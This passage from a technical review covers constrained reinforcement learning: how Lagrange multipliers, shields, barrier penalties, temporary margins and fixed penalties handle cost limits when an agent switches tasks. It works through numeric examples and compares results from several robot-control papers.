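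This works particularly well when the cost limit changes, because the limit doesn't affect which policy is best for a given λ. One trained policy can therefore serve every limit. Suppose the office cuts the delivery robot's limit from 4 bumps to 2, which raises λ* from 6 to 8. With α = 0.5, the robot exceeds the new limit by 2 bumps, then 1, then 0.5, and so on, for a total of 4, without any retraining. The designer could avoid these extra bumps too by measuring the policy's cost at several values of λ beforehand and looking up the value that matches the new limit. A new reward is harder to handle because the policy has learned to trade cost against the old one. It would need retraining unless the reward was also one of its inputs.

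Calvo-Fullana and colleagues developed the method for a different reason, and that reason also limits what setting λ in advance can achieve. They describe an agent that moves between a base and two regions. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. The solution is to choose at random between the two moves available at each location.

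No fixed multipliers reliably produce this behaviour. If time in each region earns as much as time at the base, every policy scores the same, including one that never visits the second region. If the regions earn more, the agent prefers to stay in one of them forever, and if they earn less, it returns to the base too often. Starting with the correct multipliers is therefore not always enough. But as long as the multipliers keep changing, a region the agent neglects becomes more valuable until the agent goes there, so its behaviour over time can meet both requirements.

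Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that it does so in the long run if some policy meets the requirements by some margin and the measurements are unbiased. The average reward comes within η_λB²/2 of the best possible, where η_λ is the multiplier's step size and B bounds how far a single step can be from its target. A larger step size therefore weakens the guarantee on reward. The proof gives little assurance about the time just after a switch, because a single burst of violations has a negligible effect on an average over unlimited time.

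*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) replaces the agent's λ input with a running record of how well the agent has met the constraint. The two inputs contain similar information, because the basic update computes λ from the same running sum. The method adds a bounded adjustment to the agent's reward for each change in the record. A related earlier method instead imposed an infinite penalty once the agent had violated the constraint.

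### Adjust λ during deployment on a new task

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, tested a multiplier that adjusts itself on tasks the agent has never seen. Their agent is a Transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. It learns from records of a teacher that searches for a hidden goal or speed limit and then uses what it finds. After training, the agent's weights stay fixed, and it adapts to a new task by reading the history of its own actions, rewards and costs on that task. This is known as in-context learning.

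Their method, A-Lag, adds a component that predicts the immediate cost of each action. The program multiplies each action's probability by exp(−λĉ), where ĉ is the predicted cost, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose two actions are equally likely and one has a predicted cost one unit higher. The probability of the higher-cost action falls from 50% to 27% when λ = 1, and to 5% when λ = 3.

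λ starts at zero on every new task. After each episode, the program sets

λ ← λ + η(C − B)/B_max

and keeps the result between zero and λ_max. C is the episode's cost, B is the cost limit for the current task, and B_max is the largest limit used in that environment. Kwon and colleagues set η equal to λ_max, which makes the multiplier fast. In the HalfCheetah environment, λ_max is 10 and B_max is 15, so an episode with a cost of 12 under a limit of 6 raises λ by 4.

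They compared this adaptive multiplier with the same trained agent at λ = 0 and at a fixed λ chosen on training tasks. DarkRoom is a grid with a hidden goal and obstacles. In PointGoal and CarGoal, a robot cannot sense goals or hazards until it reaches them. HalfCheetah and Ant are simulated running robots with a hidden speed limit. Excess cost is the average over episodes of max(0, C − B), a per-episode version of gross violation.

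| Environment | Episodes over the limit: λ = 0 | Fixed λ | Adaptive λ | Excess cost: λ = 0 | Fixed λ | Adaptive λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 20.9% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| PointGoal | 13.9% | 13.7% | 13.7% | 4.24 | 4.43 | 3.88 |
| CarGoal | 20.1% | 18.7% | 16.4% | 5.72 | 5.06 | 3.99 |
| HalfCheetah | 18.2% | 18.0% | 15.8% | 2.20 | 2.25 | 1.99 |
| Ant | 21.0% | 17.4% | 18.4% | 1.56 | 1.78 | 2.23 |

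The adaptive multiplier had the lowest excess cost in every environment except Ant, even though it started at zero. This result doesn't test choosing λ for each task in advance, because the fixed multiplier had the same value for every task in an environment. In PointGoal, CarGoal and HalfCheetah, that value was also lower than the level the adaptive multiplier typically reached, so the adaptive multiplier's stronger penalty could explain part of the difference. Kwon and colleagues did not include a run that started at a positive λ and then adapted, which would have tested a warm start more directly.

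In Ant, the multiplier made violations rarer but larger. The cost predictor predicts only one step ahead, so an action with a low predicted cost can still lead to high-cost ones later. Kwon and colleagues prove that raising λ never increases the predicted cost for a given history, but this result doesn't extend to the actual cost of an episode.

They also recorded λ throughout each deployment, though only on training tasks. In the navigation and running environments, mean λ peaked within the first three episodes and then declined slowly. In DarkRoom, it peaked around the tenth of 50 episodes. The peaks in all environments were between 25% and 46% of λ_max. The one-parameter model predicts this rise and decline when a multiplier starts too low and overshoots. But the agent was also learning about the task from its growing history, and would have needed a smaller penalty as it learned to avoid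 costs. An average over many tasks cannot separate the two explanations.

On the test tasks, the violation rate and excess cost both fell after the first episode in every environment. This looks like a short burst of violations, probably caused only in part by λ = 0, because cost also dropped sharply after the first episode in HalfCheetah and Ant for a similar agent with no multiplier. The program cleared both λ and the agent's history before each new task, so every deployment effectively followed a full reset. The task never changed during a deployment, and no version of the agent carried λ over to the next deployment.

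### Let a network output the multiplier

A program could also train a neural network to output λ from a description of the task. If similar tasks need similar multipliers, the network could give a good starting value for a task it has never seen, without solving for one. In the closest existing work, *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the agent's state as the input. They want the agent to stay safe in every state instead of on average over an episode. That requires a separate multiplier for each state, and a network can represent far more of them than a table could. With separate multipliers, the penalty for risk can be high near a hazard without making the agent too cautious elsewhere.

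These networks have a known stability problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that the multiplier lags behind the policy and overshoots, as a single multiplier does, and that the network then spreads each error to similar states. Safe states near a hazard can receive unnecessary penalties. Valid penalties can also disappear, because an agent that has learned to avoid a hazard collects little new data there, and training on other states can overwrite the penalty.

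The same could happen between tasks. Suppose λ is w₁ for task A and w₁ + w₂ for task B, where w₁ and w₂ are adjustable weights, and α is 0.1. If the agent exceeds the limit by 10 on task B, a gradient update raises both weights by 1. This raises λ by 2 on task B, twice as much as the basic update would, and by 1 on task A, where the agent has not violated anything. A table with a separate multiplier for each task would have left task A's value unchanged.

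Zhang and colleagues' remedy has two parts. They add a quadratic penalty on violations, which works much like the proportional term in PID control. They also stop applying the gradient update directly to the network's weights. The program first calculates what the multiplier should be in each sampled state, using

λ_target = max(0, λ + ρF)

where F measures how unsafe the state is under the current policy and ρ is the strength of the quadratic penalty (not SA-PD's mixing coefficient). It then trains the network to match these targets. In the example with two tasks, the target for task B would be 1 higher than before instead of 2, and the program could include task A's old value among the targets to keep it from changing.

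They report steadier training, higher return and better safety than existing methods, and multipliers that identify risky states well, even in scenarios outside the training data. But they developed the method for one task at a time. Across a sequence of tasks, training on the current task could still erase what the network had learned about earlier ones unless the program kept data or targets from them.

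## Protect the switch by means other than the multiplier

A penalty changes behaviour only through further training, so a good starting value for λ does not protect an agent whose policy is already unsafe on the new task. In the earlier example, λ was correct but cost began one unit above the limit, and the agent accumulated 64 units of gross violation. Some researchers conclude that a weight which rises after violations is unsuitable for the first steps of a new task. They instead restrict risky actions when a change is coming, or raise the penalty before cost reaches the limit. Two simpler measures are to lower the limit temporarily and to keep the penalty fixed.

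### Restrict actions when a change is coming

The adjustment-speed constraint, which Tomashevskiy proposed in July 2026, compares how much the agent will have to adapt with how much it has managed to adapt before. In the merging-car experiment, a small neural network condenses recent driving into a list of numbers that describes the current traffic. A second network forecasts that list ten updates ahead. The distance A between the current list and the forecast is the adaptation required.

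To estimate capacity, the program looks at earlier traffic changes after which the agent's average violation rate over the next 1,000 timesteps stayed within a tolerated level. The capacity C is a chosen quantile of the sizes of those changes, and the ratio ρ = A/C says whether the coming change is too large. When ρ exceeds 1, the program lowers the highest predicted danger it allows in an action:

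h = h₀ − k·max(0, ρ − 1)

Suppose h₀ is 0.6, k is 0.4 and ρ is 1.5. Then the threshold h drops to 0.4, so the car may no longer take an action with a predicted danger of 0.5. A shield, a filter between the policy and the car, replaces that action with the least dangerous permitted one, or with a cautious fallback if no action is permitted. The shield needs no training to take effect.

The program can also subtract the predicted danger, weighted by β·max(0, ρ − 1), from the reward. This weight acts like λ, but it is set by a forecast instead of past violations.

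Both uses depend on A and C being good measures, and their definitions give some reason to doubt that they are. C counts only the changes from which the agent recovered, so 10 recoveries from changes of a certain size would raise C even if the agent failed after 90 others. A returns to nearly zero once traffic has changed and the forecaster expects it to stay that way, so the extra protection ends even if the policy has not yet adapted. A also grows when traffic is about to become easier.

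The experiment compared four agents over ten random seeds. Each figure is a share of timesteps in violation.

| Agent | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 | Worst 1,000-step window |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 6.9% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| Reward penalty only | 5.6% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Shield only | 5.1% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Both | 4.4% | 4.0% | 5.4% |

Using both measures cut early violations by about a third, but the shield alone did better on the other two counts. The combination's early advantage over the shield is uncertain because their 95% confidence intervals overlap.

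The worst-window column also conflicts with its definition. Each early window is a 1,000-step window, so the worst window's rate cannot be lower than the early average. Yet the agents with only a penalty or only a shield have worst windows of 4.2% and 3.4%, below their early averages of 5.6% and 5.1%. At least one column was not calculated the way the paper describes, so the shield's lead on the worst window is hard to interpret.

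In Tomashevskiy's plot of violation probability by time since the latest switch, the curves were spiky, and the fully protected agent had a lower violation probability than the unprotected one over parts of the interval. Because traffic changed with probability one half at every timestep, only about one timestep in 1,000 came ten or more steps after the latest switch. A run of 20,000 timesteps therefore has about 20 such observations.

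When switches were less frequent, the shielded agent still had fewer early violations than the unprotected one, although the gap varied. Even the rarest switches came every 100 timesteps on average, so the experiment supports shielding an agent in constantly changing traffic but doesn't show how the method handles an isolated switch. The reported results also don't include how well the car did its task.

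### Three constraints that change with the traffic

Two months earlier, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) described LILAC+, which applies three constraints to the same merging task. An action must satisfy all three.

The context-based constraint sets minimum gaps and times to collision according to current and predicted traffic density, aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise. The adaptation-speed constraint raises these minimums when a predicted change exceeds the agent's capacity to adapt. This capacity is the largest recent change after which the safety layer returned to permitted actions without using its fallback.

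The soft-to-hard constraint turns a cost budget for the whole run into a limit on the next step. If the agent has 10 left for 100 steps, it may incur 0.1 per step. The program divides this allowance by a factor that grows with predicted risk and with any shortfall in adaptation capacity. A factor of 2 would reduce the allowance to 0.05.

Under the strongest traffic changes, the results over 30 runs were:

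| Agent | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.1 | 177.6 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.8 | 119.5 |
| LILAC+ | 1.6 | 109.7 |

Fixed constraints alone removed 97% of the violations. LILAC+ removed about two thirds of the remainder but earned 8% less reward than the fixed constraints. Reward fell by about 0.4 units for each violation the fixed constraints prevented, and by about 3 units for each further one LILAC+ prevented. That larger loss may be worth accepting if a violation is a crash, but most of the reduction in violations came from having any enforced constraint at all. LILAC+ also kept slightly less clearance than the fixed constraints, so it did not reduce violations simply by staying further away from everything.

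In the ablations, the full set of constraints led to fewer violations than any partial set. The paper shows this in a figure, with no table of counts for the partial sets, so the size of each constraint's contribution is unclear. The comparison also gave LILAC+ an advantage it might not have on a road, because its context detector read the traffic regime directly from the simulator. The violation counts cover whole runs, so they do not show how many followed a switch. As in the adjustment-speed experiment, no agent used a Lagrange multiplier.

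### Raise the penalty before cost reaches the limit

An agent can do without a forecast if the penalty depends on how close it is to the limit. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, call the multiplier a remedy applied after violation. Their method, PCPO, adds a barrier to the objective, a term that grows steeply as cost approaches the limit. If the slack is the amount by which cost is below the limit, the barrier has the same effect on the policy as a multiplier of

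1/(τ × slack), up to a maximum of τ

The constant τ controls how sharply the barrier rises. With τ = 20, the penalty per unit of cost is 0.05 at a slack of 1, 0.5 at a slack of 0.1, and 5 at a slack of 0.01. It reaches 20 just before the limit and stays there if cost exceeds the limit. PCPO also rewards exploration near the boundary.

Yang and colleagues criticise the multiplier because it cannot jump to the required value, which is the lag described above, and because it imposes no penalty while the agent satisfies the constraint. The second criticism holds only when λ is zero. A positive λ still penalises cost below the limit, which keeps a settled agent's behaviour stable.

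In the one-parameter model with the barrier, the agent settles 0.048 below the limit on the task with m = 2. After the switch to m = 5, the slack shrinks to 0.012 and the penalty rises to match the new λ*, without a violation. The agent loses about 0.05 units of return per update on either task. If cost starts one unit above the limit on the task with m = 5, the barrier applies its full penalty of 20 at once. Cost returns to the limit in about six updates, with a gross violation of 3 instead of 64.

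These results assume continuous updates and exact cost measurements. With a policy step size of 0.01, the barrier's slope at the new resting point is too steep for the policy to settle, and cost oscillates between about 0.005 and 0.08 below the limit. Measurement errors larger than the slack would make it hard to tell which side of the limit the agent is on. Like an upper bound on λ, τ has to exceed every λ* the agent will encounter. With τ = 20 and a λ* of 30, cost would settle 10 units above the limit.

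PCPO's published tests used single tasks. Four simulated robots had to move under a speed limit, and the cost limit was half the cost of an unconstrained agent. PCPO finished below the cost limit on all four robots. TRPO-Lag, which combines TRPO with a multiplier, finished above it on three and earned less reward than PCPO on all four. On HalfCheetah, the limit was 450, and the mean final costs were 432 for PCPO and 515 for TRPO-Lag. A logarithmic barrier alone was not enough to keep costs below the limit, since IPO, an older method that also uses one, exceeded it on three of the four robots.

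The 2025 version of the paper, by Yang and colleagues, reports the same TRPO-Lag results, and its appendix gives settings that make the comparison less even. TRPO-Lag's multiplier started at zero and could not rise above 2, whereas PCPO's equivalent penalty could reach 20. If a robot needed a penalty above 2, TRPO-Lag could not have met the limit however long it trained.

The same appendix offers a proof that PCPO accumulates less gross violation than Lagrangian methods from any starting policy, by a gap that grows without bound. This cannot hold in general, because a Lagrangian agent may have no violations at all if the limit never binds. The proof compares lower bounds on how much each method improves its objective, and a higher lower bound does not imply a lower cost.

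### Lower the limit for a while

Around a switch, a program can keep the multiplier and enforce a stricter limit, d − M, where M is a safety margin. Suppose the agent has settled at the stricter limit before the switch from m = 2 to m = 5. λ still has to rise by 3, so cost rises as far above the stricter limit as it would have risen above the real one. Cost therefore exceeds the real limit only if this rise is larger than M, and only by the difference. The table uses α = 0.1, with η = 0.01 as before, and compares return with the best return possible under the real limit.

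| Margin | Highest cost above the real limit | Gross violation | Return lost per update before the switch | Return lost per update once settled after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.51 | 26 | 0.28 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 9 | 0.63 | 2.13 |
| 0.76 | 0 | 0 | 1.05 | 3.33 |

A full margin is about 0.25 units of cost for each unit by which λ* rises, and holding it loses a lot of return. Holding a margin of 0.76 for 500 updates after the switch loses about 1,540 units of return and prevents 76 units of violation, or roughly 20 units of return for each unit of violation prevented. With a margin of 0.25, the loss is about 8 units of return for each unit prevented. The first part of the margin prevents the most violation per unit of return lost because it removes the long, shallow parts of the burst.

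With α = 0.01, no margin is large enough, because cost rises by 1.64 and an agent whose limit is 1 cannot start more than 1 below it. With PID control, a smaller margin is enough. At a proportional gain of 5.3, cost exceeded the limit by at most 0.35, so a margin of 0.35 would cover the burst, at a loss of about 1.5 units of return per update after the switch.

The margin works best when the switch is known in advance. If the program lowers the limit by 0.76 only at the moment of the switch, λ starts rising immediately, but cost still peaks 0.39 above the real limit. The gross violation is about 14, compared with 76, and the agent loses no return before the switch.

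A sudden change in dynamics may need a different margin. If worn brakes will double the delivery robot's bumps, it has to keep to 2 bumps per shift beforehand to stay within its limit of 4 afterwards, which reduces its deliveries from 42 to 28.

Removing the margin can cause violations. If the agent has settled at the stricter limit on the task with m = 5 and the program suddenly restores the real limit, cost starts 0.76 below it. λ then falls too far, cost overshoots by 0.46, and the gross violation is 46. Raising the limit steadily over 500 updates reduces the overshoot to about 0.04 and the gross violation to about 4.

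*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) proposes a similar schedule for ordinary training, called simmering. The cost budget starts very strict and gradually rises to the target. This is meant to teach the agent quickly which actions are extremely unsafe while its budget is small, so that it violates the constraint less often during training.

Other researchers recommend the opposite. *Safety Modulation* (2025) starts with a limit above the target and lowers it steadily, because an untrained cost critic may penalise the wrong actions and early caution may stop the agent from exploring. *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) also loosens the constraint early in training to help exploration. Both concerns could apply after a switch, when the cost critic has learned from the old task. But restarting a loose schedule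 at every switch would permit violations, as the temporary limit in the ADRC method does. Loosening the limit therefore makes much more sense for an agent in a simulator, where violations are harmless, than for one that learns while in use.

### Fix the penalty

A fixed penalty cannot lag, oscillate or wind up. In the one-parameter model, a permanent penalty of 4 prevents the burst at the switch from m = 2 to m = 5. On the first task, the agent stays at zero cost but gets a return of −2 instead of the −0.5 that the limit allows. After the switch, its cost rises to the limit and stops there.

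If the designer instead chose the penalty for the first task, the result is very different. With a penalty of 1, cost rises towards 4 after the switch and stays there. After about 81 updates, the agent has accumulated more violation than in the entire burst with an adaptive multiplier, and the total keeps growing. Coursey and colleagues tested a fixed-penalty method, Safe EWC, on task switches, along with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which computes its multiplier from scratch at every update.

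*Position* makes the most developed case against fixed penalties. Ray and colleagues had already objected that nobody knows beforehand which penalty yields which level of safety, and *Position* shows how much trial and error it can take to find a suitable one. In one test, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be inactive. It took seven training runs to find a coefficient that achieved this without removing far too many parameters.

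In another experiment, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 fixed penalty coefficients, spread over six orders of magnitude, brought it close to 70%, but 15 of 20 dual step sizes did. The classifier trained with a multiplier was 84% accurate at the target, compared with 74% for the fixed coefficient that came closest to it. A finer search might have found a suitable coefficient, as the paper acknowledges. The comparison also uses only the end of each run, so it provides little evidence about violations during training, which are the reason for considering a fixed penalty at a task switch.

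For some problems, no fixed coefficient works. The paper gives the example of minimising cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below a limit between 0 and 1. With a coefficient below 1, the penalised objective is lowest at x = π/2, where sin x is 1 and violates the limit. With a coefficient above 1, it is lowest at x = 0, which is much further below the limit than necessary. At exactly 1 the two endpoints tie, so no fixed coefficient selects the point where sin x equals the limit. A multiplier under proportional-integral control found that point. An agent could face the same difficulty if a moderate level of risk earned less than a mixture of very cautious and very risky behaviour.

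The paper also objects that lowering a coefficient can look like routine tuning, while loosening a limit visibly changes the requirement. It accepts fixed penalties for preferences with no clear threshold, and grants that they are simple to use and often adequate. For a firm limit, it recommends direct enforcement if the problem's structure allows, and otherwise suggests a multiplier as a reasonable first choice.

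Defenders of the multiplier can extend this argument to the other safeguards. LILAC+ and the adjustment-speed constraint need a usable forecast and a way to predict which actions are dangerous. A barrier needs an accurate estimate of the distance to the limit, and someone must choose the size and duration of a temporary margin. A multiplier needs only the measured cost and the limit, and it will eventually correct a bad starting value. It can also work alongside the other methods. A shield or a margin can cover the first steps after a switch while λ adjusts, although a shield that prevents violations also removes the signal that makes λ rise. If the program then removes the shield, the policy may not have learned enough caution, and the burst of violations may still occur.

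## How much does the optimal multiplier differ between tasks?

Storing or estimating a multiplier for each task is worthwhile only if λ* changes too much between tasks for reusing the previous task's multiplier to work well. In the best available measurements, λ* varied about sixfold across eight robot tasks with the same cost limit. Those values depend partly on how the program scales reward and cost, so they are hard to interpret without accounting for the units.

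### A price in units of return per unit of cost

Because λ* is the slope of the best return against the cost limit, its units are return per unit of cost. At the constrained optimum, any small policy change that adds cost also adds return at this rate. If a change offered a better rate, the agent could raise its return by making that change and offsetting the cost elsewhere. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* shows that although loosening the limit moves the whole optimum, the multiplier captures the effect on return without requiring us to work out how the policy would change.

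The delivery robot's λ* of 6 deliveries per bump would become 60 if each delivery scored ten points. If each bump instead counted as ten units of cost, with a limit of 40, λ* would be 0.6. In every case, the best permitted behaviour has 4 bumps. In general, multiplying rewards by ρ, and costs and their limit by κ, multiplies λ* by ρ/κ. The units of cost also change how fast λ reaches λ*. With ten units per bump, each violation is ten times larger and λ has a tenth as far to go, so the same α closes the gap a hundred times as fast.

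λ* depends on how tight the limit is, even when the units stay the same. The robot's λ* is 1 at a limit of 9 bumps, 6 at a limit of 4 and 8 at a limit of 2. In a constrained Markov decision process, λ* never rises as the limit loosens, provided the agent may choose at random between policies at the start of each episode. By mixing two policies, the agent can reach any point on the straight line between their costs and returns, so the curve of best return against cost never bends upwards.

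Without such mixing, the multiplier can vary less regularly with the limit. *Multiplier Sensitivity in Isoperimetric Optimal Control* (2026) studies control problems in which an accumulated total must equal a set amount. When these problems are nonlinear, the best value need not be a smooth or concave function of that amount, and the solutions for different amounts may belong to disconnected families. The multiplier then does not always equal the rate at which the best value changes with the amount. The same could happen with a neural-network policy if a slightly looser limit made a very different behaviour best.

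### Rewards ten times larger

If every reward increases tenfold after the agent in the one-parameter model has settled on the task with m = 5, λ* rises from 4 to 40. With η = 0.01 and α = 0.1, cost peaks 3.0 above the limit after about 27 updates, and the gross violation is 360. The gross violation was only 76 after the switch from m = 2 to m = 5, which actually made risk more rewarding. A multiplier that moved by 0.035 per update would need more than 1,000 updates to rise from 4 to 40.

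Stooke and colleagues remove this problem by rescaling the cost gradient in the policy update. They multiply it by

β = ‖∇J‖/‖∇J_C‖

which is the length of the reward gradient divided by the length of the cost gradient. The policy then pays an effective price of λβ per unit of cost. If rewards grow tenfold, so does β, and λ can stay where it is.

Rescaling was tested on PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 25 and rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. Without rescaling, the three agents learned very differently. At the largest scale, the controller behaved as if its gains were a tenth of their nominal size, and λ had still not reached its final value when training ended. With rescaling, the curves of cost, return and λ were nearly identical. Each agent kept one reward scale for its whole run, so the test did not include a switch. Rescaling should still help at a switch, because β responds to the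 current gradients without violations having to add up first.

With exact gradients, β would equal the unscaled multiplier at the constrained optimum, so the rescaled λ* would be 1 on every task whose limit binds. In practice, gradients are estimated from samples, and sampling noise makes them longer. Suppose that at the delivery robot's limit the true reward gradient has length 6 and the true cost gradient has length 1, and that noise in other directions lengthens them to 10 and 1.25. The unscaled multiplier is then 6/1 = 6 and β is 10/1.25 = 8, so the rescaled λ* is 6/8 = 0.75.

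- If every reward grows tenfold, the noise grows with it. β becomes 80, and λ* remains 60/80 = 0.75.
- If a new task makes each bump worth 12 deliveries while the noise stays the same, β rises only to about 11.5. λ* becomes 12/11.5, or about 1.04.

So rescaling cancels a change of units but corrects for only part of a real change in the trade-off. It also doesn't account for the cost limit. If the limit tightens, both gradients stay the same, but λ has to rise to push cost down.

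Another approach is to standardise the reward and cost signals before weighting them. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) does this for a method that judges each sampled output against others in its group. Adding the weighted signals first and then dividing the total by its standard deviation would make each multiplier affect the weights on all the other signals. For example, if reward and cost vary independently with standard deviations of 3 and 1, raising λ from 0 to 4 raises the standard deviation of the total from 3 to 5, which cuts the weight on reward from a third to a fifth. Standardising each signal separately avoids this, and the paper reports that it makes the multipliers steadier. It also cancels any constant factor in the rewards, but again it doesn't cancel a real change in how much reward the agent gains by taking more risk.

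### λ* on eight robot tasks

Spoor and colleagues used the gradient rescaling in all their runs, so their multipliers measure the balance between the two gradients instead of raw return per unit of cost. In four of their tasks, a simple robot navigates a plane, and in the other four, a simulated body has to move fast without breaking a speed limit. For each fixed λ, they trained ten agents and averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training. They took λ* to be the value at which the smoothed curve of cost against λ crossed the cost limit, then trained ten agents at that value.

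The table gives λ* at two limits per task, and the average cost of the agents trained at each λ*.

| Task | Limits | λ* at looser limit | λ* at stricter limit | Cost at looser limit | Cost at stricter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 25, 10 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Goal | 25, 10 | 2.31 | 4.67 | 25.5 | 8.5 |
| Button | 25, 10 | 4.33 | 7.95 | 14.1 | 11.4 |
| Push | 25, 10 | 0.73 | 2.24 | 28.1 | 11.9 |
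| Hopper | 400, 25 | 0.07 | 1.11 | 429 | 6.3 |
| Walker2d | 400, 25 | 0.53 | 1.19 | 410 | 3.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 400, 25 | 0.79 | 1.70 | 284 | 4.8 |
| Ant | 400, 25 | 0.61 | 1.28 | 506 | 0.5 |

At a limit of 25, λ* ranged from 0.73 to 4.33 over all eight tasks, but only from 1.11 to 1.70 over the four speed-limit tasks. Changing the limit within a task often changed λ* as much as switching tasks did. Tightening the limit from 25 to 10 multiplied λ* by 1.3 to 3.1 on the navigation tasks, and tightening it from 400 to 25 roughly doubled λ* on three of the speed-limit tasks. On the fourth, Hopper, λ* rose sixteenfold, but this figure is less reliable because the starting value of 0.07 is below the lowest multiplier in the sweep.

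Small differences in λ could have large effects. On Ant, raising λ from 0.61 to 1.28 cut the average cost from 506 to 0.5. On Goal, doubling λ cut cost by two thirds and return from 23.8 to 5.8. The rescaling may be responsible for some of this. In the one-parameter model with exact gradients, cost rises to m for any fixed λ below 1 and falls to zero for any λ above 1. Consistent with this, λ* was below 1 at the loose limit and above 1 at the strict one on all four speed-limit tasks. The ten agents trained at the same λ also differed widely. On HalfCheetah at the loose limit, the standard deviation of their costs was 428, larger than the average.

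The Hopper results also show that these multipliers don't equal the raw slope of return against cost. Return rose steeply with cost up to about 25, more slowly up to about 300, and steeply again beyond that. The slope at a limit of 400 should therefore be fairly high, yet the measured λ* there was the lowest of all.

The unscaled multiplier can rank two tasks in the opposite order from the rescaled one. Its average between two cost limits equals the difference in best return divided by the difference in cost. With the basic multiplier update, the Goal agents went from a return of 6.6 at a cost of 9.1 to a return of 22.8 at a cost of 25.5, a gain of about 0.98 per unit of cost. The Button agents gained about 0.27 per unit. Switching from Goal to Button would therefore lower the unscaled multiplier but, according to the table, nearly double the rescaled one.

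The next table uses these values to roughly compare rules for choosing the starting λ. Suppose λ settles on one task with a limit of 25, and the agent then switches to another of the eight tasks at random. For each rule, the table shows how far λ starts below its new optimal value on average, and how far above, counting errors in the other direction as zero. One rule is to restart λ at 1, which Stooke and colleagues suggest as a natural starting point once the gradients are balanced.

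| Starting rule | Too low, all eight tasks | Too high, all eight tasks | Too low, speed-limit tasks only | Too high, speed-limit tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to zero | 1.68 | 0 | 1.32 | 0 |
| Restart at 1 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Carry-over | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Carry-over does best among the similar speed-limit tasks. Over all eight tasks, restarting the multiplier at 1 avoids low starts almost as well as carry-over and avoids high starts much better. In the one-parameter model with α = 0.1, each unit the multiplier starts too low adds 25 units of gross violation, and each unit too high adds 15. At those rates, the average gross violation over all eight tasks would be about 19 for restarting at 1, 25 for carry-over and 42 for resetting to zero.

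λ* also depends on the learning algorithm. In a smaller experiment on Circle, Spoor and colleagues replaced PPO with soft actor-critic and got a different curve of return against cost. A multiplier measured with one algorithm may therefore be a poor starting value for another.

### Automatic updates against the best fixed value

Spoor and colleagues found that training with λ fixed at λ* usually did not beat updating it automatically. Over the 16 combinations of task and limit, the fixed λ* gave the highest return among methods that met the limit only twice, compared with seven times for the basic update and six for PID control. (On Goal with a limit of 25, no method met it.) The fixed value exceeded the limit in seven combinations and the basic update in four, by at most 11%. They attribute the fixed value's misses to smoothing in their estimates. Where cost changes so sharply with λ, a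 small error produces a large miss, which an automatic update can correct. This is another reason to keep updating a stored λ* instead of freezing it.

PID control exceeded the limit in seven combinations, but Spoor and colleagues tried only one PID setting, with a very small integral gain of 0.0001. On Goal with a limit of 10, λ had to rise from 1 to 4.67. At that gain, the rise requires a cumulative net violation of 36,700, an average of 21 per epoch over the entire run. The agents finished 17 above the limit, so the run may have been too short for λ to rise far enough.

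*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) reports an Ant task on which fixed multipliers did better. An agent with a reactive multiplier reached a return of 2,715 during training, but its final policy scored −628. Agents with fixed multipliers averaged 2,656 and had much lower costs in their worst episodes. However, the reactive result comes from a single run, and the paper does not claim that fixed multipliers are better in general.

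### Fixed multipliers for an in-context agent

Kwon and colleagues ran another sweep to set the upper bound λ_max for their deployment-time multiplier. On training tasks, they fixed λ at each of eight values from 0.3 to 1,000. For each environment, they chose the largest value up to which the final return stayed above 75% of the return without a penalty. This gave a bound of 1 in DarkRoom, 10 in CarGoal and HalfCheetah, and 30 in PointGoal and Ant.

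This thirtyfold range shows how large the penalty can get before the agent loses a quarter of its return. It should not be read as a range of λ*, because the rule doesn't require cost to meet the limit. The results also depend heavily on the rule. Kwon and colleagues also picked the value with the fewest violations among those that did not clearly reduce return. This value was 0.3 in DarkRoom and HalfCheetah, 1 in PointGoal and 10 in Ant, so PointGoal and Ant differed tenfold under this rule even though they had the same bound. No value qualified in CarGoal, so they used 0.3 as the closest.

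The units of λ also differ from those in ordinary training, because λ applies to predicted costs scaled by the standard deviation of immediate costs in that environment. In PointGoal and CarGoal, a larger λ sometimes led to more violations, so there may be no single value at which cost crosses the limit. Each result also averages over many tasks and cost limits within an environment, so the sweep doesn't measure how far λ* moves when the hidden goal or speed limit changes, which is the switch such an agent would face.

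### Measuring λ* along a task sequence

For a given sequence of tasks, the designer can find how much λ* differs by measuring it on each task with the algorithm and scaling the agent will use. After each switch, training continues until cost settles at the limit, and the program averages λ over several full oscillations. Training on each task should start from the policy learned on the preceding tasks, since skills learned there can change λ*. Spoor and colleagues trained every agent from scratch on one task, so their values don't include this effect.

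Repeating the sequence with several random seeds shows how uncertain each average is. The key comparison is between the change in λ* from one task to the next and its spread for the same task across seeds and visits. If the changes are no larger than the spread, a stored multiplier will be about as wrong as one carried over from the previous task. Logging β would show whether a change in λ* came from the units or from the trade-off.

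Using an automatic multiplier also takes much less computation than a sweep. Spoor and colleagues swept 25 multipliers with ten seeds each, which took 250 runs per task at roughly 23 processor core-hours per run. Ten runs with an automatic multiplier would take about 230 core-hours per task instead of 5,750, assuming that each task gets as much training.

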